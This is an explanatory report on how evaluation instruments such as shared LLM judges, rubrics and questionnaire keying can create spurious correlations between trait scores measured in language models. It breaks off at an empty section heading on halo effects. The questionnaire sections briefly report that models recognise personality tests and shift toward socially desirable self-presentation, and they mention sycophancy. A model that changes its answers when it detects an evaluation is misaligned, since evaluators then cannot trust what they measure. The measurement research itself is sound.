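# Spurious correlations between measured traits created by evaluation instruments

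## Why two scores can correlate when the traits do not

A correlation between two trait scores is spurious when the measuring procedure produces it and the traits themselves are not correlated. Psychologists have long faced this problem when scoring people by questionnaire and by rating. It now also affects the evaluation of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because researchers score these models for properties such as honesty, caution or extraversion and then check whether the scores correlate. If honest models tend to be harmless, a test of one property is partly a test of the other, and training for one may help with the other. Neither conclusion follows if the scores correlate only because the same judge gave both.

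Suppose a researcher gives several hundred prompts to 24 language models and has another language model rate every response from 1 to 5 for honesty and from 1 to 5 for harmlessness. The models with high average honesty scores also have high average harmlessness scores. Petrova and Burden (2026) ran a similar study in *Pressure Reveals Character*. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios, including 217 on honesty and 104 on safety (their term for harmlessness), using one main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, and one five-point scale. Models that did well in one category tended to do well in others. Across the 37 behaviours that make up the categories, the average pairwise correlation was 0.54, which they took as evidence of a general alignment factor.

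A trait is the property a researcher wants a score to measure, here honesty or harmlessness. The instrument is everything that turns behaviour into a score: the test items, the wording and layout around them, the answer format, the judge, the rubric and the formula that combines the marks. The judge is the language model or person that marks the responses, and the rubric is the written criteria and scale the judge applies. The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two scores rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. If both scores are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, r equals their covariance, which is the average product of the two scores.

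Psychologists usually say "construct" for what this report calls a trait. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes construct validity as whether measurements accurately reflect the phenomena they are meant to measure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to judges: a judge's verdict must stay the same when an edit to the response does not change the construct, and must change when a minimal edit does. A judge can fail either requirement and still produce scores that look orderly.

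### Across models or across responses

A correlation depends on the units it is calculated across. In the case above, the units are 24 models, each with a pair of average marks. The researcher could instead correlate the two marks across a single model's several hundred responses, and might find the opposite relationship. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives a human example. People who respond faster are generally also more accurate, yet any one person who hurries makes more mistakes. Something similar could easily hold for language models. The more carefully trained models might be both more honest and more harmless, while within each model the franker answers to dangerous questions are more harmful.

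The gap between levels can also be one of size. Using the 1930 United States census, Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, found a correlation of 0.203 between being Black and being illiterate across individuals. Across the country's nine census divisions, the correlation between the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was 0.946; across the 48 states it was 0.773. Robinson's formula connecting the levels, rearranged, is

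r(total) = η₁η₂ · r(between) + √(1 − η₁²) · √(1 − η₂²) · r(within)

where η₁² and η₂² are the shares of each variable's variance that lie between groups, r(between) is the correlation of the group averages and r(within) is the average correlation inside the groups. Now let the groups be language models and the individuals be responses. If 20% of the variance in each mark lies between models, the model averages correlate at 0.9, and the two marks are unrelated inside every model, then the correlation over all responses pooled is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. A researcher could report 0.9, 0.18 or 0 from the same spreadsheet, and each figure would be correct for its own unit.

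Evaluators of text-generating systems have already encountered this problem. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) is about measuring how well automatic metrics for natural-language generation (NLG) agree with human ratings, and it describes three ways to group the data. One can pool every output from every system, correlate across systems for each input and average the results, or correlate across inputs for each system and average those. Any two of the correlation measures compared produced different rankings of the metrics, and the rankings differed more when the measures grouped the data differently.

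Each scenario in Petrova and Burden's design tests one behaviour, so the honesty and safety scores come from different conversations and can be compared only across models. The only links between the two scores are the model that held both conversations and the judge that read them.

### Trait, method and noise

Take models as the units and standardise both scores, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 across the 24 models. The honesty score X₁ and the harmlessness score X₂ are then each a sum of three parts:

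X₁ = a₁T₁ + b₁M₁ + c₁E₁

X₂ = a₂T₂ + b₂M₂ + c₂E₂

T is the trait. M is whatever the instrument adds to or subtracts from a model's score for reasons other than the trait. E is noise, the chance variation in which responses the model produced on that run and how the judge marked them. If T, M and E each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, then a² + b² + c² = 1 for each score, and a², b² and c² are the shares of its variance due to trait, method and noise.

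M affects correlations only if it differs between models. If a judge marks every model half a point too low, all 24 scores shift equally and the correlations don't change. But if it gives an extra half point to models with a certain style, that does contribute, because only some models have the style. Surface features can have a large effect on judgments in this way. Chen and colleagues found that predictors using only the surface form of responses reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including human votes, in five public sets.

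Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had three language-model judges rate 2,500 responses from 25 models and 151 people rate a subset of 300. Across models, the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, while the people's ratings correlated with it at only 0.44. Length is a legitimate part of verbosity, so the difference need not all be error, but it suggests that the judges relied on length where people attended to something else, such as needless elaboration. The same judges' ratings of responsiveness (how far a model adapts to and engages with the user) correlated with length and formatting at 0.16 at most across responses. A bias towards length in these judges would therefore do little to create a correlation between verbosity and responsiveness, because it would barely affect the responsiveness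 scores.

The algebra makes this exact. Each score is a sum of three parts, so the covariance of two scores is a sum of nine covariances. Six of the nine pair unlike parts, for instance the honesty trait with the noise in the harmlessness score, and the usual model sets these to zero. What remains is

r(X₁, X₂) = a₁a₂ · r(T₁, T₂) + b₁b₂ · r(M₁, M₂) + c₁c₂ · r(E₁, E₂)

or in words, trait covariance plus method covariance plus error covariance. The method term needs both b₁ and b₂ to be different from zero, and it needs the two method parts to be correlated.

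The error term is zero when the two scores come from separate responses, as in Petrova and Burden's scenarios. It may not be zero when the judge bases both scores on one response, because an unusually bad response lowers both. Setting the six unlike pairs to zero is also an assumption that can fail. If honest models add more caveats, and the judge rewards caveats when scoring harmlessness, then the trait in one score correlates with the method part of the other, and the terms no longer separate cleanly.

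The standard definition of common-method variance comes from *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2003), which describes it as variance "attributable to the measurement method rather than to the constructs the measures represent". The paper defines method broadly, to include item content, scale type, response format, general context and the rater's habits. It takes the same equation, without the error term, from Cote and Buckley (1988) and concludes that the method is a "rival explanation" for any correlation between measures that share a method.

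### A worked example

Let 50% of the variance in each score come from the trait, 30% from the method and 20% from noise. Let honesty and harmlessness truly correlate at 0.2 across the models. One judge marks both, and whatever it adds to a model's honesty score it adds in the same proportion to that model's harmlessness score, so the two method parts correlate at 1. The noise in the two scores is independent. Then

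r(X₁, X₂) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4

The observed correlation is twice the true one, and three quarters of the observed correlation comes from the judge. Even if honesty and harmlessness were unrelated, the scores would still correlate at 0.3.

These round shares are plausible. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff et al., 2024) collects seven meta-analyses of measures from psychology, business and neighbouring fields, in which the average shares are 41% trait, 24% method and 33% random error. With these averages and the same true correlation of 0.2, the formula gives an observed correlation of about 0.32. Organisational researchers dispute whether method variance is as large as such figures suggest. The figures also describe instruments for people, and a language-model judge may not have the same proportions.

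### Which way the error goes

Noise alone always pulls a correlation towards zero. If the scores have no method part and their errors are independent, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by a₁a₂, which cannot exceed 1. Psychologists call this attenuation. Charles Spearman's 1904 correction reverses it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that would recur if the researcher measured again.

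Contreras had 25 language models describe their own behaviour in a questionnaire and compared these self-descriptions with human ratings. The ratings had reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62, so even a perfect match could not have produced observed correlations above roughly 0.55 to 0.78. For verbosity, the observed correlation was 0.40, and correcting for noise in the ratings raised it to 0.71, though with only 25 models the uncertainty interval around 0.40 includes zero. For the other four traits, the corrected correlations stayed between −0.18 and 0.26, so noise in the ratings does not account for the mismatch on those traits. When Contreras correlated self-described verbosity with ratings one prompt at a time, the average correlation was only 0.22, roughly as expected when each score rests on fewer ratings and is therefore noisier.

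Spearman's correction does not remove correlation caused by a shared method. In the worked example, repeating the measurement with the same judge would reproduce both the trait part and the method part, so each score would have a reliability of 0.8. Dividing the observed correlation by this reliability gives 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, which is further from the true 0.2 than the uncorrected 0.4. Collecting more responses from each model has the same effect. As the noise averages away, the trait and method shares grow in proportion, from 50% and 30% towards 62.5% and 37.5%, and the observed correlation rises towards 0.5. A very large evaluation with one judge can therefore be very precise but less accurate than a small one.

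The correction can also produce an estimate that is too low. If one judge scores honesty and another scores harmlessness, and their biases are unrelated, the observed correlation in the example is 0.1. Dividing by the trait share of 0.5 would recover the true correlation of 0.2, but dividing by the reliability of 0.8 yields 0.125. Podsakoff and colleagues warn in their 2024 review that corrected correlations come out too low when method variance inflates the reliabilities.

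With noise pulling down and a shared method usually pushing up, the net error depends on the true correlation. Keeping the shares at 50%, 30% and 20%, the observed correlations are:

| True correlation of the traits | Two judges with unrelated biases | One judge, same bias on both traits | One judge, opposite biases on the two traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
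| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

When one judge scores both traits with the same bias, the observed correlation is too high if the true correlation is below 0.6 and too low if it is above. At exactly 0.6, the observed correlation is correct, although half of it comes from the judge.

A 2003 review by Podsakoff and colleagues illustrates the same crossing with estimates for human attitude scales. The trait supplies about 30% of the variance and the method about 41%, and the average correlation between methods is 0.556. With these values, two unrelated attitudes would show a correlation of 0.23, and two perfectly correlated ones would show only 0.52. A true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.32, which is nearly correct, but about seven tenths of that 0.32 is method covariance. An observed correlation that matches the true one therefore does not prove that the instrument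 is sound.

Inflation and deflation have a second sense, easily confused with the first, in which the observed correlation is compared with the one the same noisy scores would have if only the method part were removed. In the worked example that figure is 0.1 / 0.7, or about 0.14. The observed correlation is a weighted average of this figure and the correlation between the method parts: 0.7 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.4. The method therefore raises the correlation when the method parts correlate more strongly than the scores would without them, lowers it when they correlate less strongly, and has no net effect when the two figures are equal. Both reviews take this rule from Cote and Buckley. By this standard, one judge with one bias always inflates the correlation, even when noise has lowered the observed figure below the true one.

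Using two different judges does not guarantee independent methods, either. If the judges' biases correlate at 0.5, as they might when both models learned from similar text, the method term in the example is 0.15 and the observed correlation is 0.25. Contreras found a hint of shared bias between two quite different instruments. The models' self-descriptions of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language-model judges but at only 0.18 with ratings by people, although the judges' and people's ratings correlated at 0.59. A component shared by the self-descriptions and the judges' ratings, but absent from people's ratings, would explain this. The sample of 25 models is too small to exclude the simpler explanation that all three reflect one common factor.

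The same mechanism can produce negative correlations. A judge that favors full and direct answers may raise a model's honesty score for giving them and lower its harmlessness score for the same reason. The method parts then correlate at −1, and the correlation in the example becomes 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. An evaluator who saw that number might report a trade-off between honesty and harmlessness, even though the two traits are weakly positively correlated in these models. Questionnaires can have the same effect, because a habit of agreeing raises the score on a trait when agreement counts toward it and lowers the score when the items are reverse-keyed (agreement counts against the trait). *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) traces most of the variation between models on personality questionnaires to directional habits of this kind.

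### Explanations that are not artifacts

A large observed correlation may be real. Statisticians often call any correlation without a direct causal link "spurious", including one caused by a third variable. In the narrower sense relevant to measurement, a correlation between traits is genuine if a third variable causes it by acting on the models themselves. Such a correlation is part of r(T₁, T₂), and a perfect instrument would measure it.

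Honesty and harmlessness could plausibly have such a common cause. Developers who spend heavily on alignment training usually train for both, and larger models may follow both kinds of instruction better. For ability tests, Kearns argues that when researchers extract underlying capabilities from benchmark scores without allowing for model size, the dominant capability they find is largely a stand-in for size. Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between their alignment scores and an index of general capability across the 19 models with data. As a rough guide, two traits that each correlated at 0.72 with capability and had nothing else in common would correlate with each other at 0.72², or 0.52.

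They also raise the possibility that the pattern is an artifact of developers applying similar training to many objectives. In the narrower sense of "artifact", this would instead be a common cause, because the training really did make the models both more honest and more harmless. However, a developer could break the link by training for honesty alone. Evidence from inside a single model is scarcer. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) reports weak overlap between most pairs of values but a relatively high positive correlation between harmlessness and honesty in the model Qwen3-4B, and presents this as a sign of shared underlying mechanisms.

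One trait may also influence the other. A model that will not deceive has a reason to refuse to write a phishing email, so its honesty makes it less harmful. Harmlessness could also reduce honesty, if training a model to refuse dangerous requests teaches it to be evasive about what it knows. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* discusses seven possible explanations for a correlation of 0.34 between marital discord and antisocial behaviour: influence in either direction or both, each direct or through an intermediate variable, and a third variable that affects both. It then questions the assumption that only one of the seven must be correct. The same doubt applies to language models. Capability might link honesty to harmlessness in one developer's models, while a shared training recipe might link them in another's, and a single correlation across all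 the models would combine the two effects.

Finally, the two scores may measure one trait under two names. In Petrova and Burden's taxonomy, honesty includes refusing to help with deception, and safety includes refusing to help with dangerous activities. A model that declines to write a fraudulent investment pitch could earn credit in either category. When definitions overlap, part of the correlation comes from the definitions themselves, and changing the judge will not remove that part. If the traits are distinct but the judge conflates them, the resulting correlation belongs to the method term. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes that language-model judges often conflate separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance.

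Two scores can also correlate when the traits themselves do not. The cause may be a shared judge, rubric or answer format, chance or selection in which models entered the sample, or a formula that puts the same quantity into both scores. The correlation coefficient alone can't show which explanation is right, but researchers can test what changes it. If capability is the common cause, the correlation should shrink among models of equal capability and remain after a change of judge. If honesty influences harmlessness, training that raises only honesty should also raise harmlessness. If the judge is responsible, the correlation should fall when judges with unrelated biases score the two traits. This is the idea behind the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several traits, each measured in several ways.

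## Response bias in questionnaires given to language models

When a model takes a personality questionnaire, it rates statements such as "I worry about things" from 1 to 5, and a fixed formula, rather than a judge, turns the ratings into a score. The method term can still be large, because a model may favour high numbers, "yes" or option B regardless of the statement's content. Psychologists call this response bias. If some models favour high numbers and others low ones, and each does so across scales, scores for unrelated traits will correlate.

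### Separating the lean from the trait

Test designers word some items backwards to guard against respondents who agree regardless of content. On a scale for neuroticism (the tendency to feel anxious and upset), "I worry about things" is forward-keyed, since agreeing indicates more of the trait, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, since agreeing indicates less. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who picks high ratings whatever the item agrees with both. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, cites work in which language models often agreed with both kinds of item.

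Meyer, Garcia and Wulff turned the idea into a formal test in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They write a respondent's answer to one item as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the answer scale, k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one, θ is the respondent's trait level, b is the respondent's bias and ε is noise. On a five-point scale m is 3. A respondent with a trait level of 4 and a bias of 0.5 will on average answer 4.5 to forward items and 2.5 to reversed ones. A respondent who sits at the midpoint on the trait but has a bias of 1 will answer 4 to everything.

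Now average each respondent's forward answers and reversed answers separately. With the noise averaged away,

forward mean = θ + b

reversed mean = 2m − θ + b

The trait enters the two means with opposite signs and the bias enters with the same sign. In the covariance of the two means across respondents, the terms that pair trait with bias cancel, which leaves

Cov(forward mean, reversed mean) = σ²(b) − σ²(θ)

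or bias variance minus trait variance. A negative covariance means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one that they differ mainly in bias. If trait and bias are also independent, the correlation r between the two means gives the proportions: bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the systematic variance between respondents.

Meyer and colleagues ran this test on 56 language models, treating each as one respondent. The models answered a 300-item inventory of the Big Five, the five broad traits that personality psychologists use most, and 24 instruments for attitudes to risk, which makes 29 instruments in all. Some of the risk instruments are choices between gambles. There the counterpart of a reversed item is a problem in which the risky gamble carries the label A instead of B. Every item came in a fresh conversation. For comparison they had the answers of 20,993 people to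 the personality inventory and of 1,507 people to the risk battery. The correlations between forward and reversed means on the personality inventory were:

| Trait | 56 language models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

By the formula above, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and for 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number to all 300 items, but excluding them leaves the correlations between +0.55 and +0.74. Language models often mishandle the word "not", which many reversed items contain, so Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the reversed items that have no negation. This changed the correlations by at most 0.08.

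These percentages are shares of variance, so the bias share can be high because trait variance is small. Trait variance is small here because the models cluster near the midpoint of every trait. A group of models with only a modest response bias could have a bias share above 80% if their personalities were very similar.

More capable models show less response bias, though size alone makes little difference. In April and May 2026, Meyer and colleagues collected answers from 46 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4. The open-weight models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Across the five traits, the correlation between their absolute bias and the logarithm of their size ranged from −0.14 to −0.25, and it was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased.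 Their typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was roughly double it on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to show how far the trend will go.

### Consistency without a trait

Researchers usually defend a scale by showing that its items correlate with one another after the reversed ones are recoded. Cronbach's alpha, the standard summary, approaches 1 when they do. In the models, this apparent consistency depended almost entirely on the share of items that were reversed. Across the 29 instruments, that share correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 in people.

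On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which most reviewers would accept as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the correlations fell to about zero and alpha fell as low as −0.52. The response model predicts negative alpha because 25 of the 45 pairs of items in a balanced ten-item scale have opposite keys, and after recoding, the bias pushes the two answers in each of those pairs apart. The pattern held under ten ways of prompting the models, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95, and was about equally strong in small and large models.

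A model's profile depends on which items the tester uses, so a tester could make a model look cautious by choosing the items. Meyer and colleagues scored each model once from forward items only and once from reversed items only, and the two profiles often differed, more so for risk than for personality.

They are cautious about the cause of this. Their study covers only two domains, and it tests models only in their default state and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Their response model also leaves out other habits, such as a preference for the midpoint or for extreme answers. Many of the items assume the respondent has a body or a social life. A language model with no sensible answer to a question about enjoying parties may fall back on a habit, so it is unclear whether better-suited items would reveal stable traits or whether the models have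 none.

### What follows for two different traits

Meyer and colleagues test one trait at a time. The claim about correlations between traits is derived from their model, but they do not report it as a result.

To score a scale, the researcher recodes each answer x to a reversed item as 2m − x. This restores the sign of the trait and flips the sign of the bias. If a share p of the items is reversed, the average over all items is, apart from noise,

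score = θ + (1 − 2p)b

For two scales with shares p₁ and p₂, independent traits and the same bias b on both, the covariance of the scores is then

Cov(S₁, S₂) = (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂) · σ²(b)

Suppose that bias makes up 85% of the systematic variance, about the middle of the range for the models, and that there is no noise. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with 12%, a typical figure for people.

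| Reversed items on the two scales | Correlation if bias is 85% | Correlation if bias is 12% |
|---|---|---|
| None on either | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| A quarter on each | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Half on each | 0 | 0 |
| None on one, half on the other | 0 | 0 |
| None on one, all on the other | −0.85 | −0.12 |

The traits are unrelated in every row, but changing only the wording of the items moves the measured correlation from 0.85 to −0.85. A questionnaire that works tolerably for people, whose scores acquiescence affects only slightly, can be useless for comparing models.

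Balancing one of the two scales removes the spurious correlation, but it also weakens any true one. If the traits correlate at 0.5, two balanced scales will also correlate at 0.5, and two all-forward scales will correlate at 0.93. A balanced scale and an all-forward one will correlate at only 0.19, because the bias still adds variance to the all-forward score.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the bias is the same on both scales. Meyer and colleagues found the bias most stable within a single inventory and among instruments of the same type, and less stable between self-report scales and behavioural tasks. If the biases on two all-forward instruments correlated at only 0.5, the spurious correlation would halve, to about 0.43. The risk of spurious correlation is therefore greatest among the subscales of one questionnaire, which is where researchers most often look for correlations.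 A weak correlation between a questionnaire and a task is also poor evidence that the questionnaire is free of bias, since the two may have different biases.

### Do models tend to agree?

The best-known response bias in people is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a survey states. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of the effect and tests five models for it. The models answered binary questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version asked, for instance, whether a contract clause was valid or void. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed.

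In English, changing the neutral question to a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%, depending on the model, which is the opposite of acquiescence. When the question was whether the model disagreed, Braun again counted more "no" answers in four of the five models, and concluded that the models lean towards the word "no" regardless of its meaning. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

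The conclusion about "no" depends on which figures one compares. Under the neutral wording, Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option 2,915 times and the second 479 times. Asked whether it disagreed, it answered "no" 1,390 times. A "no" to that question corresponds to the first option, so the count fell steeply from 2,915 to 1,390, but Braun compares the 1,390 with the 479. Compared by meaning, all five models moved towards the second option under every English wording. This looks more like a habit of rejecting the statement, or a preference in the neutral version for whichever option came first, than a preference for answering "no".

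Questions with known answers avoid the need for a neutral baseline. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models 14,320 prompts, such as whether it is true that someone who is probably going to be at a party might be there. They scored each model by the lower of its accuracy on items where "yes" is correct and its accuracy on items where "no" is correct, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0. Only nine of the 29 models beat chance, and most had a fixed preference for one answer. On questions with the same meaning, accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points depending on whether the wording was "incorrect" or "not correct".

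The preferred answer differed from model to model. This matters for correlations between traits because a bias shared by all models would not affect them. Meyer and colleagues also found that the bias was positive in some models and negative in others. They take this as a reason to doubt that it comes from sycophancy, the tendency of trained assistants to tell users what they want to hear, because sycophancy should push all models in the same direction.

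### One model playing many people

Researchers also use language models in place of survey respondents, asking one model to answer as many different people. The unit of analysis is then the character rather than the model, and response bias has a different effect.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) audited 37 models as simulated survey respondents. They had answers from 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 items about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change, and they gave each model the profiles of 100 of these employees to impersonate. In all 31 models they checked, forward and reversed items correlated negatively, as they do in people but contrary to what Meyer and colleagues found.

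Both results can hold under the response model. If a language model leans towards agreement or disagreement by the same amount for every character, that lean has zero variance across characters, so the covariance of forward and reversed means reduces to minus the trait variance. The lean was small on average, at 0.24 of a human standard deviation towards agreement, although individual language models ranged from −0.54 to +1.26.

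Scales that people answer differently tended to get similar answers from the models. One check on whether two scales measure different things divides the typical correlation between items from different scales by the typical correlation between items from the same scale. A ratio above 0.85 means the scales are hard to tell apart. A third of the pairs of subscales exceeded 0.85 in the human data, and two thirds did in the models' data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesise that a model reads a detailed profile as one general direction, such as "hardworking", and answers every favourable item accordingly. The models were also given all 68 items in a single prompt, which would have made it easy to answer consistently. The audit did not test whether splitting the questionnaire would keep the subscales distinct.

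The simulated answers also stayed close to the middle of the scale. The standard deviation within one respondent was 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 in people. Reversing half the items would not fix either problem, because neither consistently shifts answers toward one end of the scale.

The extra coherence affects analyses of such data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined seven chains of influence, in which one variable might affect another through a third, that had no detectable effect among the real employees. Four of the seven were statistically significant in the pooled model answers. On their overall index of similarity to the human data, the best model scored 0.81. A purely statistical generator fitted to the answers of the other 163 employees scored 0.82, and the real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89.

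### Flattering answers and recognisable questions

Balanced keying cannot remove a preference for the flattering answer. Social desirability bias is the tendency to claim attractive qualities and deny unattractive ones; *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Edwards in 1953. A respondent who wants to seem calm will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool", just as a calm respondent would. Meyer and colleagues point out that this bias counts as trait variance in their test. The 10–19% of variation between models that they attribute to traits may therefore include a good deal of self-presentation.

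Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, revealed social desirability bias by varying how many questions a model saw at once. GPT-4 answered a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20. As the batches grew, its extraversion score rose from 3.00 to 3.74 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across all five traits, scores shifted by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Telling the model that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as showing it five questions at a time. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the test from five questions with over 90% accuracy.

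Acquiescence can explain only part of the shift toward socially desirable answers. When Salecha and colleagues reverse-worded every item, GPT-4's shift shrank from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show how the bias could produce correlations. When items came in batches of ten instead of one, GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.06 standard deviations and Llama 2's by only 0.18. If models differ that much in this bias, the most biased will score highest on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and lowest on neuroticism. A researcher would then find the five traits correlated across models even if the models had no personality beyond this bias.

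Besides recognising a test as a whole, a model may recognise what a single item measures. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave models an item together with the definition of a trait or value and asked whether the item measured it. The models' average scores on F1, a measure that reaches 1 when there are no misses or false alarms, ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 across four standard questionnaires. They scored 0.09 on realistic user queries paired with possible replies, which human raters had earlier linked to the same traits and values. A questionnaire item about having "a forgiving nature" practically names agreeableness, whereas a query about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend doesn't name a trait so directly.

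Song and colleagues then tested whether this transparency makes the answers consistent. Within each model, they measured how much of the variation among item scores the intended trait or value explains. The average was 49% on a Big Five questionnaire, compared with 9% for random grouping, and 53% on a questionnaire about values, compared with 23%. For the probabilities that the same models assigned to the realistic replies, the intended trait or value explained no more than random grouping would. People's ratings of those replies did show some of the expected structure for values, so the replies themselves were not the cause.

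As a more direct test, they rewrote 84 questionnaire items to hide what each one measured. "Is talkative", for instance, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the Big Five questionnaire, the share explained fell from 49% to 24%, and it fell in all eight models. On the values questionnaire, it fell only from 53% to 43%. That share fell in five of the eight models, and the drop could be due to chance.

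This result and that of Meyer and colleagues can both be right, because the two studies make different comparisons. Song and colleagues compare traits within one model and find that models respond to the content of an item. Meyer and colleagues find little regard for content when they compare models with one another. If every model recognises agreeableness items and rates itself highly on them, each model's answers will group neatly by trait, but this adds nothing to the differences between models. Those differences may still come mostly from a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale.

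### One component behind 45 questionnaires

The largest study of correlations between questionnaires finds that one dimension links most of them. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires written for humans, on subjects from empathy and anxiety to political attitudes. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. The first component captured 47.1% of the variance and the second 12.0%. If all pairs of questionnaires were equally related, a first component of that size would mean a correlation of about 0.46 between any two, ignoring sign.

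To find out what the component measures, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology students rate 300 items on six properties, and could match 289 of these items to the models' answers. Two properties predicted how an item related to the component after adjustment for the others. Models high on the component gave higher answers to items about inner life, such as feelings and sensations, and lower answers to items that would make a respondent look good. The researchers conclude that the component partly reflects how readily a model attributes experiences to itself and partly how much it gives or avoids socially desirable answers. Together, the six ratings explained 22.1% of the variation among items.

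As a second piece of evidence, the models disagreed less with each other when asked to answer as a typical human, and the typical variance of an item fell by about 61%. Plisiecki and colleagues built a new score that gave most weight to the items on which disagreement had shrunk most, and it correlated with the component at 0.86. These results fit the idea that models differ in what they will claim about themselves, not in what they believe about people. However, the correlation is weaker support than it looks because both scores use the same original answers.

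The component could be a response bias of the kind that Meyer and colleagues describe, since the scoring method does not rule this out. Instead of using the questionnaires' published keys, Plisiecki and colleagues weighted the items by a factor that they extracted from the models' own answers. Under the response model above, if models differ more in bias than in trait, the main factor in the raw answers will tend to be the bias, even on a balanced questionnaire. Scores built on 45 such factors would then correlate strongly simply because they share that bias.

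The items at the two ends of the component strengthen the suspicion. Models that scored high on the component gave higher numbers to a statement about overwhelming emotions when upset, but lower numbers to one about getting "worked up" when something unpleasant is coming. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales. Its published version runs from 1 ("very true") to 4 ("very false"), so a low number means agreement. If the models saw the scale in that order, the high-scoring models were agreeing with the items at both ends.

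However, a tendency to agree cannot fully explain the results, because item content would then predict little about the answers, and it did predict something. The most plausible explanation is a mixture of a bias toward one end of the scale, a bias toward socially desirable answers, and a real difference in what models will say about their inner lives. To separate these, researchers would need to score the same answers with the published keys and split them into forward and reversed items.

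Whether a model's willingness to claim feelings is an artifact depends on what the researcher says the score measures. It contaminates a score for empathy or mindfulness, so a correlation between those two scales is not evidence about either trait. But the willingness itself may be a stable property of the model. For 35 items that appeared in two different questionnaires, the models' average answers correlated at 0.92 between the two. Developers may well train models not to pose as human, but Plisiecki and colleagues doubt that they aim for a position on this dimension, because two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro, scored 1.42 and −10.34. Self-attributed experience could turn out to be a trait if researchers measured it under its own name and checked it against what models say in ordinary conversation, though the scores should not be read as evidence that a model has the experiences.

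Firmer evidence that models differ in more than their response habits comes from a study without personality items. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open-weight models rate over 100,000 words on 14 dimensions, such as how arousing, concrete or moral they are, with five repetitions of each rating. Because every model rated the same words, the variance can be divided into a part shared by all models, a part for each model's general lean, a part for how a particular model rates a particular word, and noise. The shared part averaged 32.1% of the variance. The part for how particular models rate particular words averaged 16.9%, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for the gender that models associate with a word.

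These individual ratings were not random. Each model's deviations on one dimension were easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 than from other models' deviations. Some of the 16.9% may still reflect response style, since if a model uses the whole scale where others use the middle, its ratings will also look like distinct judgments of particular words. A uniform tendency towards high or low numbers cannot be the source, because the analysis assigns that to a separate term.

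## Halo effects in judges and rubrics

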